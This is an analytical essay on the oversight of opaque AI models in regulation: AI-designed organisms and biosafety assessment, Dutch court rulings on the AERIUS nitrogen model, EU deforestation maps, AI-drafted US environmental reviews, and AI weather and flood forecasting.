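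### The argument of "Black Box Biotech"

Thomas (2024) argues in *Black Box Biotech* that AI design weakens this kind of assessment. The African Centre for Biodiversity, a South African organisation that campaigns against corporate control of farming, published the briefing after working on the issues with ETC Group and Third World Network, which also criticise genetic engineering.

According to Thomas, a human genetic engineer chooses a sequence for a reason they can explain, and usually documents the work. A generative model applies patterns from thousands or millions of sequences, and its output doesn't come with sources or reasons. But assessors need to know what genetic material was added, which organism it came from and why it was chosen. Thomas argues that without this information, independent biosafety analysis becomes difficult and errors are harder to spot. It also becomes impossible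 to share profits with the countries and communities that supplied the original genetic material, and unclear who is liable for damage. Each concern corresponds to a treaty under the CBD.

Thomas also expects AI-designed organisms to contain errors like the facts that chatbots invent, and cites a 2023 estimate that chatbots did this 27% of the time. That figure is old and is weak evidence about enzymes. A company will normally test an enzyme before applying to release it, and one that doesn't work is only a failed product. An assessor should worry about an enzyme that works and also does something else, like the one that breaks down the flavonoid.

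Thomas is partly right about the information that assessors need. The company can sequence the bacterium and give them the full sequence of the added DNA. Annex III lists the donor organism and the function of the inserted DNA among the information that may be relevant, but not the designer's reasons. A designed enzyme, however, may have no donor. ProGen, a protein generator from the software company Salesforce, was trained on 280 million protein sequences, and no single one of them is the source of what it produces.

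### Judging the organism

A regulator could reply to Thomas that assessors judge the organism, not the reasoning behind its design. People have long used organisms with mutations that nobody planned. Plant breeders have exposed seeds to radiation since the last century and kept the useful mutants. Biochemists use directed evolution to improve enzymes, making thousands of random variants and keeping the best. In both cases, the only reason they can give for a particular mutation is that the result performed well.

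Knowing where a gene came from can tell assessors what to test. In the 1990s, a seed company added a Brazil nut protein to soybeans to make better animal feed. Because some people are allergic to Brazil nuts, researchers tested the protein on blood serum from people with the allergy. The serum reacted to the protein, and the company dropped the soybean. If a model had designed a similar protein from scratch, nobody would have had that reason to run the test.

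Knowing a designer's reasons can help in the same way. If the soil company had known that its model's design copied the shape of enzymes that digest flavonoids, it would have tested flavonoids first. Without that clue, it has to rely on testing a broad set of compounds, and soil contains far more than 200. Researchers can find some such clues in the features inside protein and DNA models, but mostly for concepts they already know to look for.

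Much of the difficulty comes from the enzyme's novelty, though, and would remain if the model were transparent. If a chemist designed an equally unusual enzyme and explained every choice, assessors would have better ideas about what to test, but still no experience of how such an enzyme behaves in soil. They would have little trouble assessing a well-studied natural enzyme, even if a black box had proposed it. Requiring companies to use explainable models would therefore solve only part of the problem that Thomas describes.

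### When there is no natural comparator

The reply is weaker when the organism has no suitable comparison. Assessors can compare the soil bacterium with its unmodified parent to measure what the new gene changes, but the enzyme has no close relative, so they can't draw on decades of experience with similar enzymes. They would have neither kind of comparison for an organism with an entirely new genome.

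Today's cases are less extreme. The researchers who used Evo to design viruses could compare them with a natural one, ΦX174. Juhas and colleagues report that some of the designed viruses outperformed it. A comparison can show this directly, but it can't show how those viruses would behave outside the laboratory, because ΦX174 doesn't have the same abilities.

In other cases, the choice of comparator is disputable. The American company Colossal Biosciences has edited grey wolves to resemble the extinct dire wolf, and says it used AI in the work. The animal is larger and stronger than the grey wolf, and Juhas and colleagues fear that escaped animals could displace wild wolves or interbreed with them. It might look like a restoration if compared with the dire wolf instead. The grey wolf is the more useful comparator for a release today because it lives in the environment that would receive the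 animal.

### When many changes happen at once

An organism with 20 genetic changes has 190 pairs of changes that might interact. Tests on the whole organism include all the interactions, so assessors don't have to study each pair. But they need to know which traits to measure, and for how long.

Sulis and colleagues (2023) used an algorithm to compare about 70,000 strategies for altering 21 genes in poplar trees to reduce lignin, the substance that makes wood stiff and hard to process. They chose seven strategies, which changed up to six genes, and grew 163 different trees. Some had more wood as well as less lignin. Juhas and colleagues take this as a sign of unintended changes. Measuring the trees can therefore reveal a side effect even without an explanation of how the algorithm made its choices.

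The bigger gap is the lack of long-term data. The published data come from trees a few months old, and poplars usually take seven to ten years to flower, so nobody has yet seen how the changes affect pollen, seeds or the insects that feed on mature trees. An explanation from the algorithm wouldn't supply those observations, although it might help researchers decide which to make first.

The number of genetic changes in an organism doesn't show how much testing it needs. In rice, a single small RNA molecule called miR529a helps control five proteins that regulate other genes. Through these proteins, it influences the plant's height and shape and the number and size of its grains. One edit to miR529a could therefore alter more traits than ten edits elsewhere.

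### Too many applications, or none

Thomas warns that AI could produce a deluge of applications. Even if assessors keep up their standards, more applications mean more mistakes. Suppose one organism in 200 would cause serious harm and assessors catch 95% of the harmful ones. With 40 applications a year, they would miss a harmful organism about once a century. With 2,000, they would miss one about every two years. In practice, they would also have less time for each application.

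AI-designed crops have not yet arrived in large numbers. Juhas and colleagues, who are very critical of the technology, say that AI is now often routine in planning plant experiments but has been decisive in only a few edited plants. AI-designed microbes may arrive sooner, since microbes grow faster than crops and American farmers have been buying gene-edited bacteria as fertiliser for several years.

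Assessing organisms one at a time can also miss their combined effect. If a regulator accepts any soil microbe that reduces clover nodules by no more than 5%, ten such microbes in the same field could together reduce them by 40%. Juhas and colleagues therefore want governments to assess the technology as a whole, including the number and variety of releases. They work for Testbiotech, a German institute that scrutinises genetic engineering, and a Greenpeace foundation supported their report. Their warnings of ecosystem collapse go well beyond the evidence in their examples, but small effects could add up even if those warnings are wrong.

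The reply that assessors judge the organism also assumes that an assessor will see it. In January 2026, the EU was planning to exempt many gene-edited plants from environmental risk assessment. A plant could qualify with up to 20 genetic changes per set of chromosomes if it contained no foreign genes, produced no known insecticide and wasn't resistant to herbicides. Juhas and colleagues estimate that over 90% of edited plants would have qualified. They argue that an AI model could search for designs that stay within the limit but have traits no breeder could obtain.

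To show this, they used ChatGPT to plan an insecticidal maize plant with fewer than 20 changes. It is only a plan, and the ban on known insecticides would have kept such a plant out of the exemption. A better example is the tomatoes and soybeans that Chinese researchers edited so that robots could pollinate them. These plants stayed below the limit, but some still made fertile pollen although the researchers meant them to be male-sterile. Those plants might therefore cross with others more easily than intended.

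### Benefit-sharing and liability

Assessing the organism doesn't address Thomas's other two concerns, because a safe bacterium could still have been designed by a model trained on other people's data. The Nagoya Protocol on benefit-sharing relies on tracing a product to the plant, animal or microbe it came from, and Thomas argues that AI design breaks this link.

Opening the model wouldn't necessarily show how much each source sequence contributed to a design. If a model learned from 280 million proteins, every one of them may have slightly affected its weights, and there is no agreed way to divide the credit. With Shapley values, a country's share could depend on whether an analyst treated its sequences as one group or as thousands of individual contributions.

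Thomas proposes avoiding this difficulty by charging companies for training on genetic data, whatever the model then produces. In November 2024, two months after the briefing appeared, CBD countries agreed on the terms of a fund that works in a similar way. Large companies that profit from digital genetic data should pay the fund 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue, as an indicative rate. Under the first option, a company with $50 million in profit would owe about $500,000, and no one would have to trace an enzyme to its origins. However, because the terms use the word "should", payment is largely voluntary unless a country makes it law.

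Thomas says it may be unclear who is liable when an automated system designed the organism. The briefing's example is a fatal 2018 crash involving one of Uber's self-driving cars, after which a prosecutor decided that the company was not criminally liable. That decision did not cover other kinds of liability. The Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol, the CBD's treaty on damage from modified organisms, puts duties on the "operator", meaning whoever controls the organism. Operators can include the permit holder, the developer or the importer. In the soil case, the company would have to respond to the damage regardless of how it had obtained the enzyme.

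Someone would still have to show that the bacterium caused the damage, which depends more on soil records from before the release than on how the model works. Opacity could matter more in a negligence claim under national law, where the company might argue that it couldn't have foreseen the effect on clover. Thomas counters that choosing to use a black box is a gamble, and that its developers should be accountable for it.

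### AI predictions as evidence

A company can also use AI to support its application, for example by submitting a model's prediction that an enzyme is harmless. The assessor then has to judge the prediction as well as the organism, and an opaque model may be the only source of a safety claim that nobody has tested.

Predicted protein structures are the best-known example. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, and by 2022 it had done so for nearly 200 million proteins. The shape can suggest what an enzyme does and whether it resembles a known toxin. Terwilliger and colleagues (2024), whom Thomas cites, call these predictions valuable hypotheses that don't replace experiments, partly because AlphaFold ignored other molecules attached to the protein. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts how proteins bind to many other molecules, but even a perfect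 structure wouldn't show how long the soil enzyme stays active in acid soil or whether its breakdown products harm earthworms.

Food-safety assessors already use simpler computer predictions to assess allergy risks. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, the UN body that sets food standards, adopted guidelines for modified foods in 2003. Assessors consider where a protein came from and compare its sequence with known allergens. They treat a cross-reaction as possible if more than 35% of the amino acids match in any stretch of 80 or more. The soil enzyme has 300 amino acids and therefore 221 stretches of 80. If just one of these had 29 matches, assessors would treat a cross-reaction as possible.

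Anyone can check this calculation by hand, but it doesn't suit designed proteins very well. The enzyme has no source organism, which is normally the assessors' first clue. The immune system recognises a protein partly by its surface shape, and proteins with different sequences can have similar shapes. A company could also ask its model for a version with 28 matches, which would pass the test but might be no less likely to cause an allergy.

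Besides making the comparison, assessors check whether digestive enzymes break the protein down and, if there is reason for concern, test it on serum from people with allergies. If a protein isn't similar to any that people have eaten safely, animal feeding studies may be necessary. Under these guidelines, a computer result mainly helps assessors decide which laboratory tests to run next.

The Codex guidelines predate AlphaFold by 15 years and set no threshold for a toxicity or allergenicity score from a neural network. They allow "other scientifically justified criteria" besides the 35% rule, so a company could submit such a score as supporting evidence. The company would have to persuade the assessors that the score applies to its protein. The OECD's approach to chemical models would be a sensible guide, particularly its requirement that an input lie within the model's domain of applicability.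 A model trained on natural allergens may have learned little that applies to a protein that matches no natural protein at more than 40% of positions.

If the company used the same predictor to choose the enzyme, the score can also overstate the enzyme's safety. Suppose the company's model proposes 1,000 equally toxic candidates, and the predictor scores each with a random error that has a standard deviation of 1 point. The candidate with the best score will look about 3.2 points safer than it is, because the company selected the one with the most favorable error. An assessor should ask how many candidates the company screened and with which tools. A score from a predictor that wasn't used in the selection is better evidence, especially if that predictor was trained on different data.

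A model's warning is more useful than a clean result. If a model flags the soil enzyme as a possible allergen, the company can run a serum test. If it flags nothing, the enzyme may be safe, or it may be too unlike the model's training data for the model to detect a problem. Ecological effects are even harder to predict, because the data to train and test models often don't exist. Juhas and colleagues note that farmers in Spain have grown insecticidal maize for more than 25 years, yet its maker, Bayer, still hasn't provided reliable data on the threat to protected insects.

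### The dispute under the Convention on Biological Diversity

Countries in the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) have argued for years about whether to jointly study the effects of AI on synthetic biology. In 2022, they set up a regular process to identify and assess new developments. Its experts identified the integration of AI as one of five trends and recommended a fuller assessment. At a meeting in May 2024, a group of countries tried to end the process. Thomas describes them as aligned with the biotechnology industry but doesn't name them. *COP16* (Sirinathsinghji and Lim, 2024) reports that the conference of CBD countries that November didn't explicitly continue the process, but that assessment survived on a smaller scale through a new expert group set up to study the benefits and impacts of synthetic biology.

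That group met in Montreal for four days in May 2026, with 28 experts present. They judged the independent study prepared for them insufficiently rigorous and rejected it, partly because it had excluded articles based on a journal's impact factor and surveyed too few people. They chose five priorities from 12 areas of new technology but had time to discuss only one, AI and computational biology.

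The experts' CBD report lists lack of transparency in "algorithmic decisions or findings" as a potential negative impact because it makes risk assessment harder. The phrase could cover both a model that designs an organism and one that predicts its safety. The report also lists better predictive modelling for risk assessments as a potential benefit. Highly competitive organisms appear on both lists, as useful in contained settings and potentially harmful if released. The experts called all this preliminary and did not estimate the size of any of these potential effects. Their report is good evidence that official experts have raised the transparency concern, but it adds no evidence that the concern is correct.

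The CBD's scientific advisory body discussed the matter in Nairobi that summer. According to Third World Network, the starting document proposed a new expert group to assess all five priority areas. The meeting produced a draft decision dated 1 August, CBD's *Synthetic biology* (2026), with square brackets around wording that countries hadn't agreed on. Paragraph 8 would create the group, with AI as one possible subject, while an alternative paragraph states that a new group "is not necessary". Both are in brackets. So is a paragraph calling for precaution, in which countries hadn't settled on "reminds" or "urges".

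The draft doesn't record which countries supported which version, but several organisations had stated their positions. The International Indigenous Forum on Biodiversity (IIFB, 2026) backed a new group and wanted it to study social, economic and cultural impacts on Indigenous peoples as well as the five technical areas. Third World Network's *Assessment and regulatory capacity* (2026) called for the CBD's plan on training and technology to focus on assessment and regulation, especially in developing countries. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research supports research on gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population faster than normal inheritance would. Its *CBD SBSTTA-28* (2026) argued that countries need the capacity to develop and benefit from the technology rather than additional assessments.

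National authorities would still approve or reject organisms if a new group were created. The group's most useful task might have been to develop a method for assessing impacts, including how to choose "appropriate baselines and comparators", as the Nairobi draft describes in brackets. Assessors will need such a method for organisms with no natural counterpart, whether or not anyone can explain the model that designed them. A small biosafety office is unlikely to develop one alone.

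The dispute then went to the UN Biodiversity Conference in Yerevan, which ended on 31 October 2026. Countries adopted a decision on synthetic biology there, according to CBD's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026).

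## Can people affected by a decision challenge the model behind it?

People can often challenge a model by appealing against the decision that relied on it. Their chances depend on what they can find out about the model and on who has to prove it right or wrong. A Dutch court set out unusually clear rules on disclosure in a dispute about farms near two peat bogs.

### The Dutch nitrogen calculator

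In December 2015, the province of Noord-Brabant granted permits for six livestock farms near the bogs, which European law protects. Manure releases ammonia, whose nitrogen fertilises the bogs and can let faster-growing plants crowd out those that need poor soil. A local conservation group, Werkgroep Behoud de Peel, appealed to the Raad van State (Council of State), the highest general administrative court in the Netherlands.

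The permits relied on AERIUS, software that Dutch authorities had to use for such decisions. An applicant enters the sources of emissions, such as a new barn, and AERIUS calculates how much of their nitrogen will land at fixed points in protected areas. According to Raad van State's *Uitspraak 201600614/1/R2* (17 May 2017), one of the six farms could keep 30,152 breeding chickens and would deposit up to 2.26 moles (about 32 grams) of nitrogen per hectare per year on one of the bogs. Around a sample hectare of the same bog, deposition from all sources was 1,300 to 1,600 moles in 2014, so the farm's share was less than 0.2%. In practice, nobody could detect such a small share by taking measurements at the bog, so the permit depended on the calculation.

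Under the national nitrogen programme of the time, the result largely determined whether a project needed a permit, a notification or neither. A project that added no more than 0.05 moles needed neither. Between 0.05 and 1 mole, a farm usually only had to notify the authorities. Above 1 mole, it needed a permit, and AERIUS showed whether the programme still had room for its nitrogen. This room came from allocating part of a predicted fall in total deposition to new projects. In its first 18 months, the programme received 4,299 permit applications and 3,103 notifications.

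### Why the court spoke of a "black box"

The court found that people could be unable to check the choices, data and assumptions behind a permit, even though anyone could use AERIUS online and it came with 190 factsheets. It said the programme could be a "black box" to them, which would put them at a disadvantage in court against the authority that ran it.

The court therefore required the responsible ministers to publish the choices, data and assumptions fully, in time and without waiting for a request. The information had to be good enough for people to assess it, or have an expert assess it, and give reasons for disputing it. Judges also needed it to decide whether the permits were lawful.

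The group's complaint about ammonia shows how this worked. The programme predicted that average deposition would fall by 385 moles per hectare, from 1,830 in 2012 to 1,445 in 2030, with existing policies accounting for 315 moles of the reduction. Calculated ammonia emissions had fallen by almost 70% since 1990, but measured ammonia in the air had stopped falling in 2000. The province replied that the prediction allowed for this. The court couldn't tell from the documents how it did, so it upheld the complaint. It asked for either an explanation of how the prediction dealt with the flat measurements or evidence that deposition was likely to keep falling.

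Benhadi (2019), in *Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht*, lists nine other gaps that the court identified. For example, the calculations behind the 0.05-mole exemption were missing, and the documents didn't explain how the government had estimated the share of farms that would close.

The ministers could repair these failures of disclosure. In May 2019, however, the court ruled out the programme as a basis for permits because of a problem that publishing every assumption would not have solved. Following a judgment by the EU's Court of Justice, it held that authorities could not allocate room for new nitrogen in advance based on benefits that were still uncertain.

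### How later rulings refined the duty

The court had already taken a similar approach to noise models. In a 2015 case about a ring road in Groningen, the minister admitted that an expert couldn't reproduce the noise study without the coordinates used in the model. The minister argued that the objectors could have made an appointment to look at them. Benhadi reports that the court rejected this argument and said the data should accompany the study, be available digitally or, failing that, be open to inspection at a place the study names.

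A ruling of 18 July 2018 limited what authorities must publish without being asked. De Poorter and Goossens (2019) explain in *Effectieve rechtsbescherming bij algoritmische besluitvorming in het bestuursrecht* that the ruling separates custom inputs, which someone enters for a particular project, from standard inputs, such as background maps and the calculation models themselves. The authority must make clear in the decision what choices it made about custom inputs. It has to supply the standard inputs and the full custom data only if people ask for them in time. The case concerned a new road near Rotterdam, and the objectors asked for the full data so late that about 1,500 pages arrived six days before the hearing. The court excluded those pages from the case and did not blame the minister.

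The duty to disclose extends well beyond nitrogen cases, because the Dutch Supreme Court adopted the AERIUS approach in August 2018 and the highest court for social security followed in May 2019.

Once people have the information, they can also argue that the model is wrong, but this is harder. AERIUS ignores nitrogen that lands more than 25 kilometres from its source. Campaigners objected that about 88% of the nitrogen lands beyond that distance, according to Dutch News' *Council of State rejects call for stricter nitrogen limits on construction projects* (2023). The court still found the limit reasonable because deposits farther away were too difficult to trace to a particular source. A court can therefore accept an assumption that leaves out most of an effect, if the authority states the assumption openly and gives a good reason for it.

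Small deposits cause a similar dispute. AERIUS treats anything below 0.005 moles per hectare per year, or 0.07 grams of nitrogen, as zero. *Reflectie over de (juridische) noodzaak van flankerend beleid* (Backes and Petersen, 2026) notes long-standing doubts about whether the software is suitable for calculating such small contributions at a particular place. In 2025, the farm minister asked the Council's advisory division about a limit of 1 mole (Raad van State, 2025). A group of members of parliament later argued for 0.5 moles in *Motie van het lid Boomsma c.s.* (Boomsma, 2026). A higher limit would avoid refusing permits over numbers that may mean very little. But if a hundred farms each deposited 0.4 moles on the same hectare, the 0.5-mole limit would count their combined 40 moles as zero.

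### Could a learned model meet the same duty?

AERIUS is a process-based model rather than one learned from data, so if a judge asks how a prediction accounts for a measurement that doesn't fit it, someone should be able to look up the answer.

If a neural network had predicted the fall in deposition instead, the ministers could have published its training data, version and test results, along with the policy scenario that officials fed into it. This would have covered the choices and assumptions that people made, but not any assumptions the network had learned, because nobody wrote those down. If the court had asked how the network allowed for the flat ammonia measurements, perhaps nobody would have known.

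Even so, the network might pass the court's test, because the court would also have accepted evidence that deposition was likely to keep falling. Researchers could train the network on data up to 2005 and check whether it correctly predicted the next ten years. On this reading, an authority could defend a model it couldn't explain if it had tested the model well, while a readable model might not be enough without testing. This is only an interpretation, since the court had no reason to consider learned models in the AERIUS cases.

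Publishing a model's inputs may also reveal less than it seems to. Benhadi describes a 2014 noise case in which someone had entered a correction that the rules did not allow. The software ignored the correction, so it made no difference. An expert could establish this from the program's rules. With a neural network, the expert would have to change the input and run the model again, which requires access to the model as well as the data.

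De Poorter and Goossens doubt that disclosure is enough. They point out that the citizen still has a heavy burden of proof, that companies may keep some information confidential and that the rest may be hard to explain in ordinary language. Some faults also show up only when somebody compares many decisions. If a model wrongly refuses one farm in 50, a single farmer can't tell whether the refusal was a mistake or part of a pattern. The two lawyers therefore want a person, not the software, to reconsider a decision after an objection. They also want authorities to check whether the objection reveals a problem that affects other people.

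One suggested model for legislation is French law, which lets people ask how much an algorithm contributed to a decision about them, what data it used and what weight it gave each parameter in their case. An agency could answer the last question for a ten-line scoring formula. It could also list the weights for a map made from 64 unexplained numbers, but the list would mean little to the person who asked.

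### A wrong pixel on a coffee farm

The EU's deforestation law bans the sale in the EU of cocoa, coffee and five other commodities if they come from land deforested after 31 December 2020. After a series of lengthy postponements (Condon, 2026, *New January 1 EU deforestation regulations launch looks set in stone*), the law is about to take effect. It will apply to large and medium-sized companies from 30 December 2026 and to most smaller ones from 30 June 2027 (Mercer, 2026, *EU deforestation deadline puts coffee traceability to the test*). The earlier date can also affect smallholders outside Europe, because large buyers may start asking them for records.

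An importer has to collect the coordinates of every plot and assess the risk of deforestation. A single point is enough for most plots of up to four hectares. The quickest way to assess the risk is to compare the coordinates with a map of forest in 2020 and a map of later tree loss, and an authority checking the importer can do the same. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has made a 2020 forest map, which is optional to use and not legally binding. If the map shows a plot as forest, that is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the plot legally counted as forest.

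The legal definition of forest covers land of more than half a hectare with trees taller than five metres and a canopy that shades more than 10% of the ground. It excludes land used mainly for farming, including farms where crops grow under trees. Much coffee and cocoa grows this way. A satellite image of such a farm mostly shows the shade trees, not the bushes below them, so a map could show tree cover perfectly and still misclassify the farm under the law.

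If a map shows such a farm as forest in 2020, replacing a few old shade trees can later look like deforestation, much as pruning might have in the cocoa case. The opposite mistake hides real damage, because clearing a forest that the 2020 map shows as farmland will not raise an alarm.

Small plots are especially easy to get wrong. A plot of 70 by 70 metres, about half a hectare, covers 49 squares on a map with a 10-metre grid, and 24 of them are on the edge. If the farmer's phone records the plot as a single point and is off by 10 or 20 metres, the point may land in the neighbour's forest. An average accuracy score would not settle the farmer's case, since accuracy varies by region.

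The farmer can collect evidence that the land was already a farm in 2020, such as dated photographs, sales records or a sharper satellite image from that year. The map isn't binding, so the importer can accept this evidence. But an importer with thousands of suppliers may find it cheaper to drop the farm than to check its evidence. That would be a private company's choice about where to buy coffee, so a court would have no official decision to review.

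If a European authority blocks the shipment, the importer can appeal. The regulation also lets others with a "sufficient interest" go to court, but national law decides who has one. A farmer in Ghana might have to bring a case in Amsterdam or Hamburg over a few sacks of cocoa. If the authority were Dutch, the AERIUS rulings would provide a good argument for disclosing the choices and data behind any map it had relied on. They would not help a farmer whose buyer had switched to another supplier.

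A cooperative could make such disputes more practical by collecting evidence for all its members at once and showing the map-maker that the same kind of farm is repeatedly mapped as forest. Correcting the map would help every farmer in the area, including those whose buyers never told them why they lost a sale.

### Language models in American environmental reviews

Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), US federal agencies must study the environmental effects of major projects, such as mines and power lines, before approving them. In an April 2025 memorandum, the president told agencies to "make maximum use of technology" in this work, as Beveridge & Diamond's *Using AI in NEPA Analysis and Permitting* reports.

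PermitAI, a set of tools from the government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, is part of this effort. The tools search more than 140,000 past documents, process public comments and help draft new reviews. The laboratory's *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (2026) describes a drafting test run with OpenAI. Nineteen experts prepared 102 tasks from published reviews by 19 agencies. AI coding agents then searched the source documents, wrote the requested sections and revised them. The laboratory calls the results promising but says the systems still need human oversight.

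The announcement gives no error rate, so it doesn't show how much checking a draft needs. The tasks come from published reviews, which the models might have been trained on. An agency considering the tools should ask how the testers dealt with this, and how the agents did on reviews written after the models' training ended.

The drafts cite their sources, which makes them easier to check than a forest map. An invented citation is fairly easy to detect, since software can look up every document in the list. Documented examples of invented citations in federal environmental reviews are hard to find, though this may be partly because people seldom look for them. A real citation that does not support the sentence it follows is harder to detect, because somebody has to read the source. If six of a review's 300 citations have this fault, a reader who checks 30 at random has a 47% chance of finding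 at least one. Checking 100 raises the chance to 91%, but could take an unpaid volunteer weeks.

Using AI to process public comments creates a different risk. Suppose 10,000 people write about a proposed mine, and one of them is a hydrologist who has found an error in the groundwater model. A program that groups similar comments could file the hydrologist's comment under "concerns about water", and the agency might then answer the general concern without correcting the error. In *AI is entering federal permitting*, the Northern Alaska Environmental Center welcomes better searching of old documents but wants public oversight to keep pace with the tools. The agency could publish the groups along with the original comments so that the hydrologist could see where the program had put the objection.

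Researchers are also linking past lawsuits to the reviews they challenged. Bhattacharjee (2026) expects this to help predict risks to projects and identify the grounds on which people repeatedly sue. An agency could use this information to find and improve weak analysis, but it could also use it to reword what judges tend to criticise without changing the analysis.

### How American courts review an agency's model

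According to Saren's *Using AI in NEPA Review* (2025), it is an open question whether a court would uphold a review written by AI. Older cases about scientific models give some idea of what judges would ask. Judges usually decide whether the agency used the model reasonably and whether the administrative record (the file of material behind the decision) supports the result, rather than whether the model is right.

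In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2001), power companies challenged a model the Environmental Protection Agency had used to set limits on pollution. In some states, power plants were already burning more fuel than the model predicted for 2007. The court sent the predictions back to the agency because it had not explained the mismatch. The companies' complaint resembled the Dutch one about ammonia, and again the challengers didn't need to understand how the model worked. The EPA then gave a fuller explanation but kept its numbers, and in 2004 the same court accepted them.

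*Lands Council v. Powell* (2005) concerned a logging project in Idaho. The US Forest Service had used a model to predict how much sediment would wash into streams, but the model left out some relevant factors. The court held that the agency should have disclosed this in the environmental review itself. By the same reasoning, an agency that relies on a neural network would have to disclose the network's known limits, such as poor accuracy outside the region its training data came from, but it could not disclose limits that nobody has tested for.

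Challengers have had a harder time since May 2025, when the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about a railway in Utah. The Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies' choices about what to study and in how much detail. It also said that a flaw in a review need not overturn the approval unless there is reason to think a better review might have changed the agency's decision. O'Connor, Schneider and colleagues (2026) found that courts were using the ruling to limit their review and defer more to agencies.

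Agencies can still lose in court. In December 2025, a federal court in Montana overturned approvals for a forest project near Yellowstone because the record lacked the specific analyses the law required, according to National Law Review's *Montana Decision Reaffirms That Federal Environmental Laws Require Specific, Record Based Analyses* (2026). In Bloomberg Government's *Environmentalists Push Reluctant Courts to Probe Permit Reviews*, a lawyer who represents companies seeking permits says that the risk of losing has fallen but "agencies still need to explain themselves".

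These cases suggest that judges will care more about an AI-drafted review's final text and evidence than about who or what wrote it. If a sentence about a river's lowest flow has no support in the record, it can be challenged whether a biologist or a language model wrote it. The challenger may never learn which one did, because courts usually leave internal drafts out of the record, and an agency could argue that prompts and intermediate AI drafts should be left out too. Without them, a challenger who finds a false statement cannot easily tell whether it is an isolated mistake or an error the tool repeats in other reviews.

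### Who has to prove what

The table compares the three situations. The entries for forest maps and AI-drafted reviews are partly interpretation, since courts have had little opportunity to rule on either.

| | Dutch nitrogen permit | EU forest map | US review drafted by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people can see | Choices, data and assumptions, with standard inputs on request | Whatever the map-maker and importer share, and possibly more if an authority acts | The finished review and the record, but probably not prompts or drafts |
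| Who can contest it | People with an interest in the decision | The importer, and the farmer mainly through the importer | People whom the decision harms, usually after raising the issue in comments |
| Who must prove what | The authority must remove reasonable doubt about harm, but challengers need specific objections | The importer must show that the risk is negligible, so the farmer may have to disprove the map | The challenger must show that the agency acted unreasonably |

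These burdens of proof determine who loses when nobody can explain a model. European nature law allows a permit only if no reasonable doubt remains that the protected area will be safe, so an unexplained prediction counted against the Dutch farms. In the United States, an unexplained sentence in a review is more likely to hurt the people who object to the project, because they must show that the agency was unreasonable. Under the deforestation law, doubt counts against the coffee farm, even if it comes only from an error in the map.

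More disclosure would therefore help some people much more than others. The Dutch group could use a published assumption immediately, because the authority had to answer its objection before relying on the permits. A coffee farmer could receive the complete forest map, prove that one square was wrong and still lose the sale, because the buyer doesn't have to respond. Requiring importers to explain a rejection to the supplier and allow time to reply with evidence would probably help that farmer more than access to the model's weights.

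## Is deployment outrunning the ability to check these models?

Deployment is far ahead of the ability to explain AI models, but not always of the ability to test them. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) had a year of AI forecasts on file before making them an official product, and it can check each new one within days. Google's flash-flood forecasts, by contrast, reached 150 countries even though reliable records of flash floods are scarce.

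One way to test whether deployment is outrunning the ability to check these models is to compare, for each use, the date people began to rely on a model with the date somebody could check it. The answer depends on the kind of check. A forecaster can check yesterday's temperature forecast with a thermometer, but may have to wait for years of research to find out why the model made that forecast.

### Weather forecasting

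ECMWF put its AI weather model, AIFS, into operation on 25 February 2025, alongside its physics-based model. ECMWF (2025) reported that AIFS beat the best physics-based models by up to 20% on many measures, including tropical cyclone tracks, and used about 1,000 times less energy per forecast. AIFS has a coarser grid than ECMWF's physics-based model, with points 28 kilometres apart instead of 9. On 1 July, ECMWF added an ensemble of 51 AI forecasts.

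The US weather and ocean agency, NOAA, soon followed, launching its own AI models on 17 December 2025. ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026) reports that the main one needs up to 99.7% less computing than its traditional counterpart. NOAA also runs a hybrid ensemble that combines AI and physics-based forecasts. By late 2025, the World Meteorological Organization, the UN's weather agency, had counted over 40 AI weather prediction systems, according to its slides, with operational ones in Germany and China as well as at ECMWF.

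In weather forecasting, testing came before deployment. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) says its archive of forecasts from AIFS, its AI model, starts in February 2024. The model now produces 15-day forecasts four times a day, so ECMWF can compare about 1,460 forecasts a year with the actual weather. Record-breaking weather is still the main gap in these checks.

Shared standards are further behind. WMO's *Artificial intelligence* calls rigorous verification essential before operational use, but WMO experts are still working out how to compare AI, physics-based and hybrid systems on accuracy, physical consistency and performance in different regions. A small national weather service choosing among 40 systems therefore has no agreed test to use. It has also lost one informal comparison. In 2025, ECMWF ran AI models from Google DeepMind, Huawei, Microsoft and NVIDIA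 every day alongside its own and published their charts and scores, but it stopped making charts from these models when it upgraded AIFS in May 2026.

The physics-based forecast is an incomplete check on AIFS because both models start from the same estimate of the current weather, which combines an earlier forecast with around 60 million observations. If that estimate is wrong over the Atlantic, both forecasts may be wrong. ECMWF describes the two models as complementary, but an agency that can save 99.7% of its computing costs will be tempted to switch off the more expensive physics-based model one day, and it would then lose this check on AIFS.

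### Flood forecasting

Google expanded its river flood forecasts faster than evidence about them was published. In 2023, Google announced in *Helping more people stay safe with flood forecasting* that the forecasts covered 460 million people in 80 countries. Grey Nearing and colleagues reported the main published test of the global model in *Nature* in March 2024. They used records from 5,680 river gauges and tested the model on gauges left out of its training. Its forecasts five days ahead were about as reliable as the leading global system's same-day estimates, or better.

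By November 2024, coverage had grown to 700 million people in 100 countries, according to Google's *How we’re helping partners with improved and expanded AI-based flood forecasting*. Google also began offering researchers forecasts for close to 250,000 points in 150 countries, using "virtual gauges" where data are scarce. Nearing's test can't have included most of those points, since it had only 5,680 real gauges. The test shows that the model can work on rivers it wasn't trained on, but it can't show how well the model works on a particular river without a gauge.

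Coverage has since passed 2 billion people. WMO has tried out AI flood forecasting with Google and the national services of the Czech Republic, Nigeria, Uruguay and Viet Nam. The pilot includes people who know the rivers, but it isn't fully independent because Google is involved.

Flash-flood forecasts are harder to check than river-flood forecasts. Flash floods follow sudden heavy rain, often in city streets where there is no river to measure, and Google Research's *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting* lists the lack of ground truth as a challenge. Google addressed this by using an AI model to extract past floods from news reports. *Google uses news reports, AI to forecast flash flooding* (Wittenberg, 2026) says that Google was issuing flash-flood forecasts in 150 countries by 12 March 2026.

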